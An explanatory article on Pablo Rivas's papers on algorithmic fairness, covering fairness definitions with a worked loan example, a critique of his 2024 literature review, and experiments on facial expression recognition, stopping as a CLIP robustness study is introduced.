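# Pablo Rivas's research on bias, fairness and the ethical assessment of AI systems

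## Pablo Rivas, his papers on AI fairness, and the terms they use

Pablo Rivas is a computer scientist at Marist University in Poughkeepsie, New York. Part of his research is on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly and how to correct those that do not. Organisations use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past examples, to help decide whom to interview for a job, admit to a university or lend money to. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat their flaws.

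Rivas received his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Texas at El Paso in 2011. According to Baylor University's staff page *Dr. Pablo Rivas*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Baylor, in Waco, Texas, from 2012 to 2015, an assistant professor at Marist College (now Marist University) until 2020, and an assistant professor at Baylor from 2020. He still held the Baylor post in April 2025, according to Baylor University's *How Baylor is leading out when it comes to AI and ethics* (2025). Marist University's current profile, *Pablo Rivas*, lists him as an associate professor at Marist and director of the Center on Responsible AI and Governance, which the US National Science Foundation funds. He wrote most of the papers discussed here at Baylor, several of them with students as first authors.

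Early reports of programs that wrongly predicted who was at high risk of committing a crime drew Rivas to the subject. He recalled them in *Do Ethics Apply to AI?* (2019), a Marist interview from his first period there. In one study, which he did not name, these errors were twice as frequent for African Americans as for white people. A single accuracy figure for the whole population would hide that difference.

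Rivas also said in the interview that US prisons hold African Americans at a higher rate than white people, which he attributed to bias in society, and that a program that learns from such records may carry the bias forward. "We must build AI that reflects the society we want to become," he said. Equal error rates would not be enough to meet that demand, because if mistakes are measured against biased records, a program could have the same error rate for every group and still reproduce the bias.

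### The papers

Only a minority of Rivas's publications are about fairness or ethics. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists 80 records under *Pablo Rivas 0001*, about six of which have fairness, bias or ethics in the title. Much of the rest concerns quantum machine learning, the robustness of models against deliberate attack, and ecological work such as recognising leopard seals in photographs. The count is somewhat low, because dblp omits two of the papers below. A longer list, figshare's *Pablo Rivas*, also includes smaller ethics papers, such as one on AI ethics for the earth sciences, but the proportion is still small. The robustness work overlaps with fairness at one point. In his 2022 *Keynote* to a workshop of the LatinX in AI group, Rivas reported that training models to resist attack had lowered their scores on several measures of fairness.

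Five papers matter most here. *Fairness issues, current approaches, and challenges in machine learning models* (Jui and Rivas, 2024) reviews the research literature. Two papers report experiments. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks, 2023; Rivas Perea is the same Pablo Rivas) describes training a network on a dataset in which some expressions were rare. *A Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Model Safety* (Rashid and Rivas, 2025) describes altering the images given to a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. The other two papers are analyses. *Marketing with ChatGPT* (Rivas and Zhao, 2023) discusses the ethics of using a chatbot in marketing, and *The New Regulatory Paradigm* (Warren Huang and Rivas, 2025) is about IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard for considering bias throughout the life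 of an algorithmic system.

| Paper | Rivas's co-authors | Venue and year | Kind of evidence | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jui and Rivas | Tonni Das Jui | *International Journal of Machine Learning and Cybernetics*, 2024 | Literature review | Which fairness problems have researchers identified, and which remedies fit which problem? |
| Amigo Galán and colleagues | Glauco Amigo Galán, Robert Marks | Preprint, 2023 | Small controlled experiment | Can a network improve its accuracy on rare categories without being told which ones are rare? |
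| Rashid and Rivas | Maisha Binte Rashid | AAAI workshop on AI for Public Missions, 2025 | Small controlled experiment | How much do random noise and deliberate attack harm a vision-language model? |
| Rivas and Zhao | Zhao, a marketing scholar | *AI*, 2023 | Ethical commentary | What should companies consider before they use ChatGPT in marketing? |
| Huang and Rivas | Warren Huang | AIR-RES conference, 2025 | Analysis of a standard | How does IEEE 7003 affect the management of bias in autonomous systems? |

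The word "fairness" fits some of this work better than the rest. Rashid and Rivas measured robustness, and Amigo Galán and colleagues compared facial expressions in their experiment rather than groups of people. The definitions below come mainly from the literature review.

### Bias and fairness

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference, which may or may not be unfair, in how an automated system treats people or categories. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains to lawyers, who tend to hear "bias" as "discrimination", that AI systems often depend on bias to produce the result their users want. For example, a lending model that favours people who have repaid earlier loans is biased towards them by design. IEEE, the engineering body behind the 7003 standard, likewise separates productive bias from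 harmful bias. Jui and Rivas use "algorithmic bias" more narrowly, for bias that the algorithm adds to whatever is already in the data. The broad sense suits the five papers better because it also covers a model that recognises happy faces more reliably than contemptuous ones.

Anyone who calls a difference in treatment unfair has to say who is treated differently and in what respect. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal across the groups that a protected attribute defines. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. In lending, "similar" might mean having a similar income and credit history.

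Anyone applying these definitions must still choose which statistic to equalise (for group fairness) or which characteristics make two people similar (for individual fairness). If past discrimination has lowered one group's incomes, a rule that treats income as relevant will be individually fair by its own measure but will perpetuate that disadvantage.

### Two formulas and a loan

Suppose a bank approves or refuses loans. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, let $Y = 1$ if the applicant would repay and $Y = 0$ if not, and let $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the bank approves the loan. $P(E \mid F)$ is the probability of $E$ among applicants for whom $F$ is true.

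Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equalized odds requires two equalities at once. The true-positive rate, here the share of repayers whom the bank approves, must be the same in both groups, and so must the false-positive rate, the share of defaulters whom it approves:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

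$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

The complaint in Rivas's interview is about a false-positive rate, if "misidentified" means wrongly marked as high risk. The formula is the same as in the bank's case, although a "positive" there is good for the person rather than bad.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The bank's model approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups.

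| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Repayers approved | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| All approvals | 76 | 55 |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity by 21 percentage points.

The bank could close the gap and reach demographic parity by approving 21 more people in group B or refusing 21 more in group A, but either change would break equalized odds. In group B, only five people who would repay are still without a loan, so at least 16 of the new loans would go to people who would default. The false-positive rate there would rise from 20% to at least 52%, while group A's would stay at 20%. In group A, only four of the people approved would default, so at least 17 people who would repay would lose their loans, and the true-positive rate there would fall from 90%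 to at most 69%.

The choice of numbers is not what causes the trouble. Write $t$ for the true-positive rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $p$ for the share of a group that would repay. The approval rate is then $tp + f(1-p)$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by

$$(t - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

which here is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The gap vanishes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if $t = f$, meaning that the bank approves defaulters as readily as repayers and might as well draw lots. A better model does not help. A perfect one, with $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, would widen the gap to 30 points.

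The bank example also shows why these definitions need careful wording. Jui and Rivas first describe demographic parity correctly, as an equal proportion of positive outcomes. Later in the review, they treat it as the same thing as an equal true-positive rate and an equal positive predictive value (the share of approved applicants who repay), and illustrate all three with a firm that interviews 10% of its male and 10% of its female candidates. The three measures give different results for the bank. Group A has a 76% approval rate, a 90% true-positive rate and a positive predictive value of about 95%, while the figures for group B are 55%, 90% and about 82%. An auditor who checked the true-positive rates and reported "demographic parity" would pass this model, although it approves a much smaller share of group B.

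The choice of formula depends largely on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes, $Y$. Equalized odds treats $Y$ as correct. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a crime-prediction program usually has to learn from arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that bias carries over into the formula, which is the worry Rivas raised in 2019. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use $Y$, but it also ignores real differences between groups, and a loan that someone cannot repay may leave that person worse off than a refusal would have.

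Individual fairness, which requires treating similar people alike, can also conflict with equal approval rates across groups. Banks usually turn a model's score into a decision with a cut-off, and the simplest way to equalise approval rates is to give each group its own cut-off. Suppose it is 600 for group A and 550 for group B. If an applicant from each group scores 570 and their finances are alike, the bank rejects the one from group A and approves the one from group B because of their group. Jui and Rivas describe this conflict and conclude that developers have to weigh several definitions of fairness against one another. That seems right, though whoever builds or buys the system must still decide how much weight to give each definition.

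### Where a remedy can act

After choosing a definition of fairness, a developer can adjust the data, the training process or the model's outputs. Jui and Rivas take this division from earlier reviews, which call the three approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Pre-processing changes the data before the model learns from it. If the bank's records contain few loans to group B, the developer can collect more, repeat the existing ones, or create altered copies of them. The developer can then use any learning algorithm without changing it. But a model trained on balanced data may still make unbalanced decisions, so someone has to check the finished model against the chosen formula.

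In-processing changes what the training procedure rewards. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer who wants demographic parity can have it minimise this instead:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times |\text{approval rate}_A - \text{approval rate}_B|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily unfairness is penalized. At zero, the bank gets its original model back, and as $\lambda$ rises, the procedure trades accuracy for a narrower gap. Adversarial training has the same goal but uses a second model, which is trained to predict the applicant's group while the first model is trained to make that prediction fail. The choice of formula determines the second model's inputs. For demographic parity, the only input is the decision. If the decision doesn't help predict the group, the approval rates must be equal. For equalized odds, the second model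 also receives whether the applicant repaid, and the decision must not improve the prediction beyond what repayment alone allows.

These categories can overlap. Amigo Galán and colleagues used a debiasing variational autoencoder, a network that learns which training examples are unusual and feeds them to the classifier more often. This changes the mix of data, as pre-processing does, but during training.

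Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. One method sets a separate cut-off for each group. Another, the reject option, leaves uncertain cases undecided, and the bank might pass those to a loan officer. Post-processing may be the only remedy available to an organisation that has bought a model and cannot retrain it. To use separate cut-offs, however, the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and must be willing to defend giving different answers to people with the same score.

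## The 2024 literature review of fairness problems and remedies

Jui and Rivas group the literature by the fairness problem each paper addresses, then set out remedies and their limits. They use this order because they think a newcomer first needs a way to get from a problem to a suitable remedy, whereas sorting remedies into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing shows when each one acts.

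### How they chose the papers

The review is a systematic mapping study, in which researchers find papers through a stated search and sort them into categories. Jui and Rivas asked seven questions: what the state of the research is, who does it and where, which problems researchers have solved, what methods they used, what difficulties remain, where the field is going, and whether authors share their code and data. They searched four databases for papers that combined terms for AI, for models and predictions, for fairness or bias, and for mitigation or explanation. The search returned 420 papers, and they ended up with 94, dated 2009 to 2022 in their chart.

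Rivas and co-authors expect their method to remain useful longer than their findings, because later researchers can rerun the search once the 94 papers are out of date, but their table of results makes that expectation harder to accept.

| Database | Search results | Kept from search | Added from references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Xplore | 74 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| ScienceDirect | 90 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
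| SpringerLink | 135 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| ACM Digital Library | 121 | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Other sources | – | – | 38 | 38 |
| Actual sum of the rows | 420 | 39 | 55 | 94 |
| Total as printed | 420 | 25 | 8 | 94 |

The printed totals of 25 and 8 add up to only 33 papers, so the rows are probably right and the totals wrong. If so, the keyword search found about two-fifths of the collection. Jui and Rivas added the rest mainly by reading the related-work sections of other reviews. They list 38 of these papers as coming from outside the four databases, so rerunning the query would not find them. The 38 include some of the field's best-known work, such as the 2016 paper in which Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds.

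A second obstacle is that the ACM search required the word "counterfactual" in the abstract. Jui and Rivas mention this near the end of the review, but the query they describe earlier doesn't include the term. A counterfactual here is an altered version of a real case, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The extra condition matters because the ACM search produced 19 of the 39 papers kept. It may explain why the collection includes psychology papers on how people imagine alternatives to past events (one from 1999, ten years before the chart begins) and why three of the five software tools in the review generate counterfactual explanations.

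Someone could follow the same general procedure but would not get the same 94 papers. The review's counts, such as the 44 papers from the United States, describe only the papers that Jui and Rivas happened to gather, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

### Six kinds of problem

| Problem | Main causes | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Missing groups, poor measurements, skewed labels | In ImageNet, a large image collection, 45% of images came from the United States and 1% from China |
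| Inherent bias | Past discrimination, unstable predictions | A hiring model learns from the past choices of a biased employer |
| Bias toward feature groups | Uneven data, confounding variables, reliance on a protected attribute | A loan model relies heavily on race |
| Decision model bias | The algorithm itself, hidden biases, misleading evaluation | High overall accuracy hides poor results for one group |
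| Lack of prediction transparency | Complex models, decisions without reasons | A model flags a patient's risk of disease without indicating what could reduce it |
| Conflicting fairness definitions | Meeting one definition can break another | Equal outcomes may require a different threshold for each group |

A confounding variable influences two things and so creates a misleading link between them. In the review's example, older people may drink more coffee and have more heart disease, so researchers who ignore age may wrongly conclude that coffee causes heart disease.

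The categories overlap. Jui and Rivas introduce decision model bias as unfairness that can arise even when the data are unbiased, but they include postcodes that stand in for race, and they define such "hidden biases" as biases in the data. The last category differs from the others because a technical fix cannot resolve a conflict between definitions of fairness, so people have to choose between them.

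### Leave-one-out unfairness

One form of inherent bias can occur without any group being worse off. Suppose a bank approves someone's car loan only because a stranger once applied to the same bank and ended up in the training data. The decision seems arbitrary, whatever the applicant's race or sex. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, gave this problem its name and measured it as follows:

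1. Train a model on the full dataset and record its prediction for each person.
2. Remove one person and train the model again, keeping the settings and random starting values the same.
3. Note whose prediction has changed.
4. Put that person back, remove someone else, and repeat.

Let $h_S$ be the model trained on the full dataset $S$, and $h_{S \setminus i}$ the model trained without person $i$. The leave-one-out unfairness that person $x$ experiences is

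$$\max_{i,k} \left| P(h_S(x)=k) - P(h_{S \setminus i}(x)=k) \right|$$

where $k$ is any possible prediction. Taking the maximum means that the score depends on whichever removal matters most to $x$. If the training involves no randomness, the score is either 0 or 1.

Removing every person in turn would have taken too long, so Black and Fredrikson tried 100 removals per dataset, or 50 for a face-matching task. One model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they removed a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education, the prediction reversed for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree, although the original model had made its prediction about her with 87% confidence. That single removal changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. Across all the removals, roughly 10% of people in the census data received a different prediction at least once.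 For face matching, the figure was about 77%, even though that model was more accurate.

Jui and Rivas first describe leave-one-out unfairness correctly, but then add that the prediction for the removed person may change, when the measure concerns everyone else. A bigger problem is that they classify it as inherent bias, which they define as bias in the data or the problem itself, as opposed to bias introduced by modelling. Black and Fredrikson concluded that leave-one-out unfairness is not inherent to the data. When they trained linear models, which add up weighted features, on the same datasets, they found far fewer changed predictions on most of them.

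A simpler model is therefore one possible remedy. On the census data it cost almost nothing, with an accuracy of 84.0% against 84.2%, though the linear model for face matching reached only 58%. Another option is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can alter the probability of any result. Black and Fredrikson proved that it keeps leave-one-out unfairness below

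$$e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stricter privacy. If $\delta$ is negligible, the limit is about 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but by $\varepsilon = 0.7$ it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Jui and Rivas discuss neither remedy. Their chapter on remedies has no section on inherent bias at all.

### The remedies and their limits

Remedies for biased training data include repeating examples from small groups, discarding examples from large ones and changing labels. In one relabelling method, called "massaging", a classifier ranks the training examples to find the best candidates for new labels. Yang and colleagues removed demeaning images of people from ImageNet and then balanced the rest by race and sex. The debiasing autoencoder that Rivas tested in 2023 is a resampling method. Jui and Rivas warn that resampling can discard information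 and leave a dataset that no longer represents the original.

The methods for bias toward feature groups mostly try to hide group membership from the model. A developer can transform the data until the groups look alike, changing each record as little as possible, or compress it into a form that keeps the information useful for the task without revealing the group. Jui and Rivas object that many methods deal with only one protected attribute at a time. A model could pass separate checks for sex and race and still treat women of colour badly.

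Developers can address decision model bias by changing how heavily they penalize each type of error. Kamiran and colleagues added a "social cost" to the ordinary penalty for each type, then adjusted the model's cut-off accordingly. Jui and Rivas note that such changes to a model or its training may make it less accurate.

Counterfactual explanations are the main remedy for lack of transparency. A program searches for a small change to an application that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. The change it finds may be useless to the applicant. The review's examples include raising one's monthly income within two days and changing one's race, although the second at least shows that the model depends on race. The review mainly offers a glossary to address conflicting definitions.

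Jui and Rivas also say that adversarial methods for fairness require a lot of computation, but to explain why, they describe a different technique, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it resists attack. The difference matters because Black and Fredrikson found that training against attacks roughly doubled leave-one-out unfairness on most datasets. Some references are also unreliable. For example, Jui and Rivas credit the What-If Tool, a program for probing trained models, to a 2012 theory paper by Dwork and colleagues. Such errors make the review less useful as a guide for newcomers.

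### Sorting by problem or by stage

Jui and Rivas say that earlier reviews generally sort remedies by the stage at which they are applied, and give two main examples. The description fits Caton and Haas's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), but the stages there also partly correspond to kinds of problem. Caton and Haas present pre-processing as a response to faults in the data, and in-processing as a response to models skewed by dominant features.

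The description fits the other survey less well. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), arranges remedies mainly by area of AI, such as classification or machine translation, and uses the three stages as a secondary view. It also lists 23 types of bias and places them on a loop in which data shape an algorithm, the algorithm affects users, and users produce new data. Jui and Rivas reuse some of its examples, including arrest records as a poor measure of dangerousness. They add an attempt to connect problems, remedies and limits in a single scheme.

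Independent evidence supports the need for such a connection. Emily Black, who co-wrote the leave-one-out paper, later worked with another team on how developers trace unfairness to its source. For *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students who had already taken a machine learning course a 45-minute lecture on how design choices lead to harm. The students then formed small groups, and each group picked a field, such as finance, and had 30 minutes to define a prediction task, identify a harm and suggest causes and remedies. They had trouble linking harms to causes and causes to remedies. One group, for instance, blamed software that offered only three racial categories for harm to Black communities in child-welfare decisions, but the researchers could see no plausible mechanism for this.

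The exercise involved one class and no comparison group, but it suggests that the gap Jui and Rivas identified is real. They did not test whether their classification closes that gap. One could test this by repeating the exercise with two classes, giving one a chart sorted by problem and the other a chart sorted by stage.

A case in the review gives some reason for doubt. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted healthcare costs instead, and costs tracked sickness differently for Black and white patients. Black and colleagues treat this as a badly chosen prediction target, so the remedy would be to choose a better one. Jui and Rivas cite the study under confounding variables, a cause of bias toward feature groups, and none of the remedies in that section replaces the target. Measurement bias, which they put under training data,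 would have been a better fit.

The scheme also separates remedies less clearly than it is supposed to. Adversarial methods appear under three of the six problems, and one paper by Madras and colleagues appears under both data bias and model bias. If the same remedy applies to several problems, knowing the problem does little to narrow the choice of remedy.

Stage also matters for practical reasons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes post-processing as suited to systems already in use. The law can also affect the choice of remedy. Black and colleagues describe an investigation, agreed in 2020, of the lender Upstart, whose model selected Black and white applicants at different rates. The investigators rejected the usual fairness techniques, apparently because those techniques use race to influence the model. Instead, they trained models on different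 combinations of features and compared the results. They found a less discriminatory model, but by then Upstart had updated its own.

A developer therefore needs both kinds of information, and Black and colleagues show one way to combine them. They found that roughly 300 of about 1,000 fairness papers studied a cause of unfairness at a particular step in building a model, and they sorted those papers by that step and by whether they identified, measured or reduced the problem. Jui and Rivas concede that sorting by stage is useful to people who develop new methods. Sorting by stage also remains common. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses the same three stages.

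### What counts as bias

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at major AI, language-processing and fairness venues and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. These papers typically asserted that biases can do harm and then defined bias only in mathematical or technical terms. More than half of them appeared after a 2020 review had urged researchers to be clearer. The percentages are approximate for the field as a whole, because Ghosh and Wilson screened only the first 250 search results for two of the four venues.

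Jui and Rivas do better than most of those papers. They define each type of bias they discuss, usually with an example, and describe discriminatory outcomes as those that systematically favour or disadvantage particular groups. But they define data bias as systematic errors that reduce a model's fairness, without specifying what they mean by fairness. Their "fairness issues" also include unexplained predictions and leave-one-out unfairness, neither of which necessarily disadvantages any group.

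The 2024 review covers kinds of harm in less detail. Ghosh and Wilson distinguish allocative harm, in which people lose opportunities or resources because of their identity, from representational harm, in which unfair portrayals encourage negative stereotypes. Most of the review's examples are allocative, such as loans, jobs and prison sentences. It comes closest to representational harm when it discusses word embeddings, numerical representations of words that can associate "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women.

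That balance is a bigger weakness now than in 2022, when the collection ends. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Ghosh and Wilson report that recent work on the harms of AI outputs has mostly concerned representation. A large language model can generate text that demeans a group or leaves it out of a story, without approving or refusing anyone. Approval rates cannot measure these harms, and there is no loan cut-off to adjust. Jui and Rivas called for fairness methods that go beyond yes-or-no decisions, but their examples were choosing among insurance plans and setting salaries.

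Rerunning their search today would only partly fill the gap. The query they describe has no term for language models, and the four databases do not include the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing research, where Ghosh and Wilson began their own search.

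## Experiments on facial expressions and on image model robustness

Resampling, one of the remedies in the 2024 review, usually depends on group labels. To show a model more examples from a small group, a developer must know which examples belong to it, and many image collections do not record that. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues proposed a debiasing variational autoencoder (DB-VAE), which picks out unusual examples without group labels. Rivas and two Baylor engineers, Glauco Amigo Galán and Robert Marks, later tried the DB-VAE on facial expressions.

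### Resampling without group labels

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. To rebuild faces well, the network has to capture the main ways in which faces differ, and Amini and colleagues found that it picked up skin colour and sex. A DB-VAE adds a classifier that shares the encoder, and training repeats this cycle:

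1. The encoder turns the training images into latent variables.
2. The program estimates how common each image's values are in the training set.
3. It draws new batches of images, giving those with rare values a higher chance of selection and those with common values a lower one.
4. The network trains on these batches, which changes the latent variables, and the program estimates again.

Rare values need not belong to a disadvantaged group. A face in deep shadow might also come up more often.

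Amini and colleagues used the DB-VAE to distinguish faces from other images. Accuracy rose for the race and sex groups that were scarce in the training data and held steady for the common ones, though a gap remained. Amigo Galán and colleagues used the method to recognise eight expressions, some of which were scarce in the training data. The method is less necessary for this task, because counting the labels shows which expressions are rare, whereas the labels "face" and "not a face" do not indicate race. The DB-VAE did not use those counts for resampling, so the experiment still tests whether it can detect scarcity without them.

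### Ten runs with eight expressions

The dataset had about 32,900 greyscale faces, of which 9,049 showed happiness and 130 showed contempt. Amigo Galán and colleagues reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained an ordinary image classifier and a DB-VAE ten times each. For every run they set aside a new random 10% of each category for testing.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here, because a program that answered "happiness" every time would score 27.5%. They therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category:

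$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

$K$ is the number of categories, $n_k$ the number of test images in category $k$, and $c_k$ the number of those the model classifies correctly. The program that always answered "happiness" would score only one eighth, or 0.125.

| Expression | Share of images | Ordinary network | DB-VAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 27.5% | 0.749 | about 0.666 | −0.083 |
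| Sadness | 16.5% | 0.330 | 0.375 | +0.045 |
| Neutrality | 15.4% | 0.407 | 0.339 | −0.068 |
| Anger | 14.4% | 0.360 | 0.390 | +0.031 |
| Surprise | 12.9% | 0.618 | 0.614 | −0.004 |
| Fear | 10.5% | 0.170 | 0.245 | +0.076 |
| Disgust | 2.4% | 0.215 | 0.341 | +0.126 |
| Contempt | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.069 | +0.069 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 0.356 | 0.380 | +0.024 |
| **Ordinary accuracy** | | 0.4775 | 0.4667 | −0.0108 |

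The original tables label mean accuracy "bias", a term from the statistical analysis of bias and variance. When Amigo Galán and colleagues write that the bias increased by 6.74%, they mean that balanced accuracy improved from 0.356 to 0.380.

Disgust and contempt, which together make up less than 3% of the images, account for all of that improvement. The gains and losses in the other six categories almost cancel out. The contempt result is fragile because each test set had only 13 such images. Over ten runs, the ordinary network recognised none of them, and the DB-VAE got about nine right in 130 attempts. Those nine correct answers account for more than a third of the rise in balanced accuracy. The evidence for disgust is stronger, with about 80 images per run and a gain more than twice the usual variation between runs. The fall in accuracy on neutral faces may be partly chance, since the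 ordinary network's accuracy on them varied widely from run to run.

Neither model was good at the task. Amigo Galán and colleagues kept the training settings from the 2019 study so that they could compare the two models, and they acknowledged that their smaller dataset needed longer training or more varied images. The difference between the models might be larger or smaller if both were fully trained.

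The experiment also doesn't compare the DB-VAE with two simpler remedies that Amigo Galán and colleagues mention, both available in standard software. One gives errors on rare categories more weight, and the other fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every category. Both use the expression labels, which the classifier needs anyway, so either might match the DB-VAE with less computation. The results support only the narrow conclusion that the DB-VAE can improve accuracy on some rare categories without information about which categories are rare.

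### Accuracy by race, sex and age

Amigo Galán and colleagues begin by asking how to build algorithms that treat everyone equally, but they did not compare accuracy across groups of people. Better balance between expressions doesn't guarantee better balance between groups, and could make the balance between groups worse. In the test images from RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the internet, 73% of the angry faces are male and 62% of the happy ones are female. A program that drew more angry faces and fewer happy ones from such a collection would tend to draw more men. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports similar links between men and anger and between women and happiness in a much larger image collection.

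Other researchers have measured group differences directly. Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), in its survey of AI incidents, quotes Rhue as reporting that both services attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and that Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after allowing for how much they smiled. Any such comparison is open to some doubt because real people never make exactly the same expression. In *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis*, Raina, Monares and colleagues therefore created artificial faces with matched expressions and different skin colours and face shapes. Several public models still appeared to have a racial bias.

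In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) trained their own networks on RAF-DB and calculated balanced accuracy within each group. They also tested data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or mirrored ones.

| Group | Share of test images | Accuracy without augmentation | Accuracy with augmentation |
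|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.4% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Asian | 15.5% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| African American | 7.1% | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Aged 20–39 | 57.5% | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Aged 70 or over | 3.2% | 51.3% | 60.8% |

Augmentation helped every group in the table but barely changed the gaps between groups. This matters for Rivas's experiment because Amigo Galán and colleagues suggest augmentation as the next step, applied mainly to the unusual images that the DB-VAE finds. That might work better than augmenting everything, but researchers would have to check the result for each group.

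A group's rarity in the data also did not reliably predict low accuracy. African Americans were the smallest racial group and had the highest accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn that results for small groups are unstable, and the test set had only five fearful African American faces and three fearful faces of people aged 70 or over. Even so, a method that gives the most help to rare faces may sometimes favor groups that already have high accuracy.

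An autoencoder can also address group differences directly if the developer has group labels. In *Balancing the Scales*, Rizvi, Seth and Narang (2024) trained one so that a second network could not predict a person's protected attribute from the latent variables. On RAF-DB they reached 70.1% for people aged 70 or over, compared with 62.2% for the best of Xu and colleagues' methods. However, training requires each person's age, sex or race, information that a DB-VAE is meant to do without.

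The most detailed evidence on age comes from *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026), which tested five publicly released models on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. Each person posed six expressions twice. All five models were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31.

Average accuracy across expressions can hide where such a gap lies. Two of the models were trained on AffectNet, another collection of internet photographs. They classified about 78% of older faces correctly overall, but only about 30% of older neutral faces, compared with more than 90% of young neutral faces. They misclassified most of the remaining older neutral faces as sad or angry. A care home that used such a model to monitor residents' moods would get false alarms about people whose faces were at rest.

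Human raters were also less accurate on older faces, by 8.6 points, and a simple classifier that used only the positions of facial features lost 8.3 points. Wang attributes most of the gap to the models, but that depends on the measure. When the AffectNet models and the raters had the same six answers to choose from, the models lost 11.7 points overall, only about three more than the raters. The evidence for Wang's view is much stronger for particular expressions, such as neutral ones, where the models lost 61 points and the raters lost 11.

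Wang then froze each network except for its final layer, which turns features into an answer, and trained a new final layer on photographs of 36 people. When all 36 were young, the new classifiers were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. When all 36 were older, the shortfall was at most about four points. Training on 18 young and 18 older people produced 76% to 94% of the improvement on older faces.

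This is encouraging for resampling, which also changes the mix of faces a model is trained on. But Wang's new layers were trained on the same kind of studio photographs used to test them, and on older people who were not in the original models' training data. Resampling can only repeat the older faces already in a dataset. None of these studies tested whether a DB-VAE narrows the age gap.

Accuracy figures also depend on who supplied the labels. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, caution against treating human labels as unbiased. If annotators see anger more readily in one group, a model that reproduces this bias will appear accurate when tested against their labels. Wang's photographs largely avoid this problem because the labels record which expression each person was posing.

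### "Unbiased" marketplace images

Rivas, Bichler and colleagues used an autoencoder for a different purpose in a 2022 workshop paper, *Bottleneck-based Encoder-decoder ARchitecture (BEAR) for Learning Unbiased Consumer-to-Consumer Image Representations*. They compressed each of almost two million images from online marketplaces into a list of 256 numbers. They hoped that the compressed versions would eventually help investigators find advertisements linked to stolen goods or human trafficking without seeing explicit pictures or identifiable faces. "Unbiased" here means that the network did not learn from category labels and so does not favour any particular set of categories. The paper does not test fairness between groups, and learning without labels does not ensure it, since the DB-VAE picked up skin colour and sex without them.

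### CLIP under noise and attack

Rashid and Rivas wanted a measure of reliability that public bodies could use before adopting vision-language models for work such as disaster response or medical diagnosis. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by finding the category name that fits it best.

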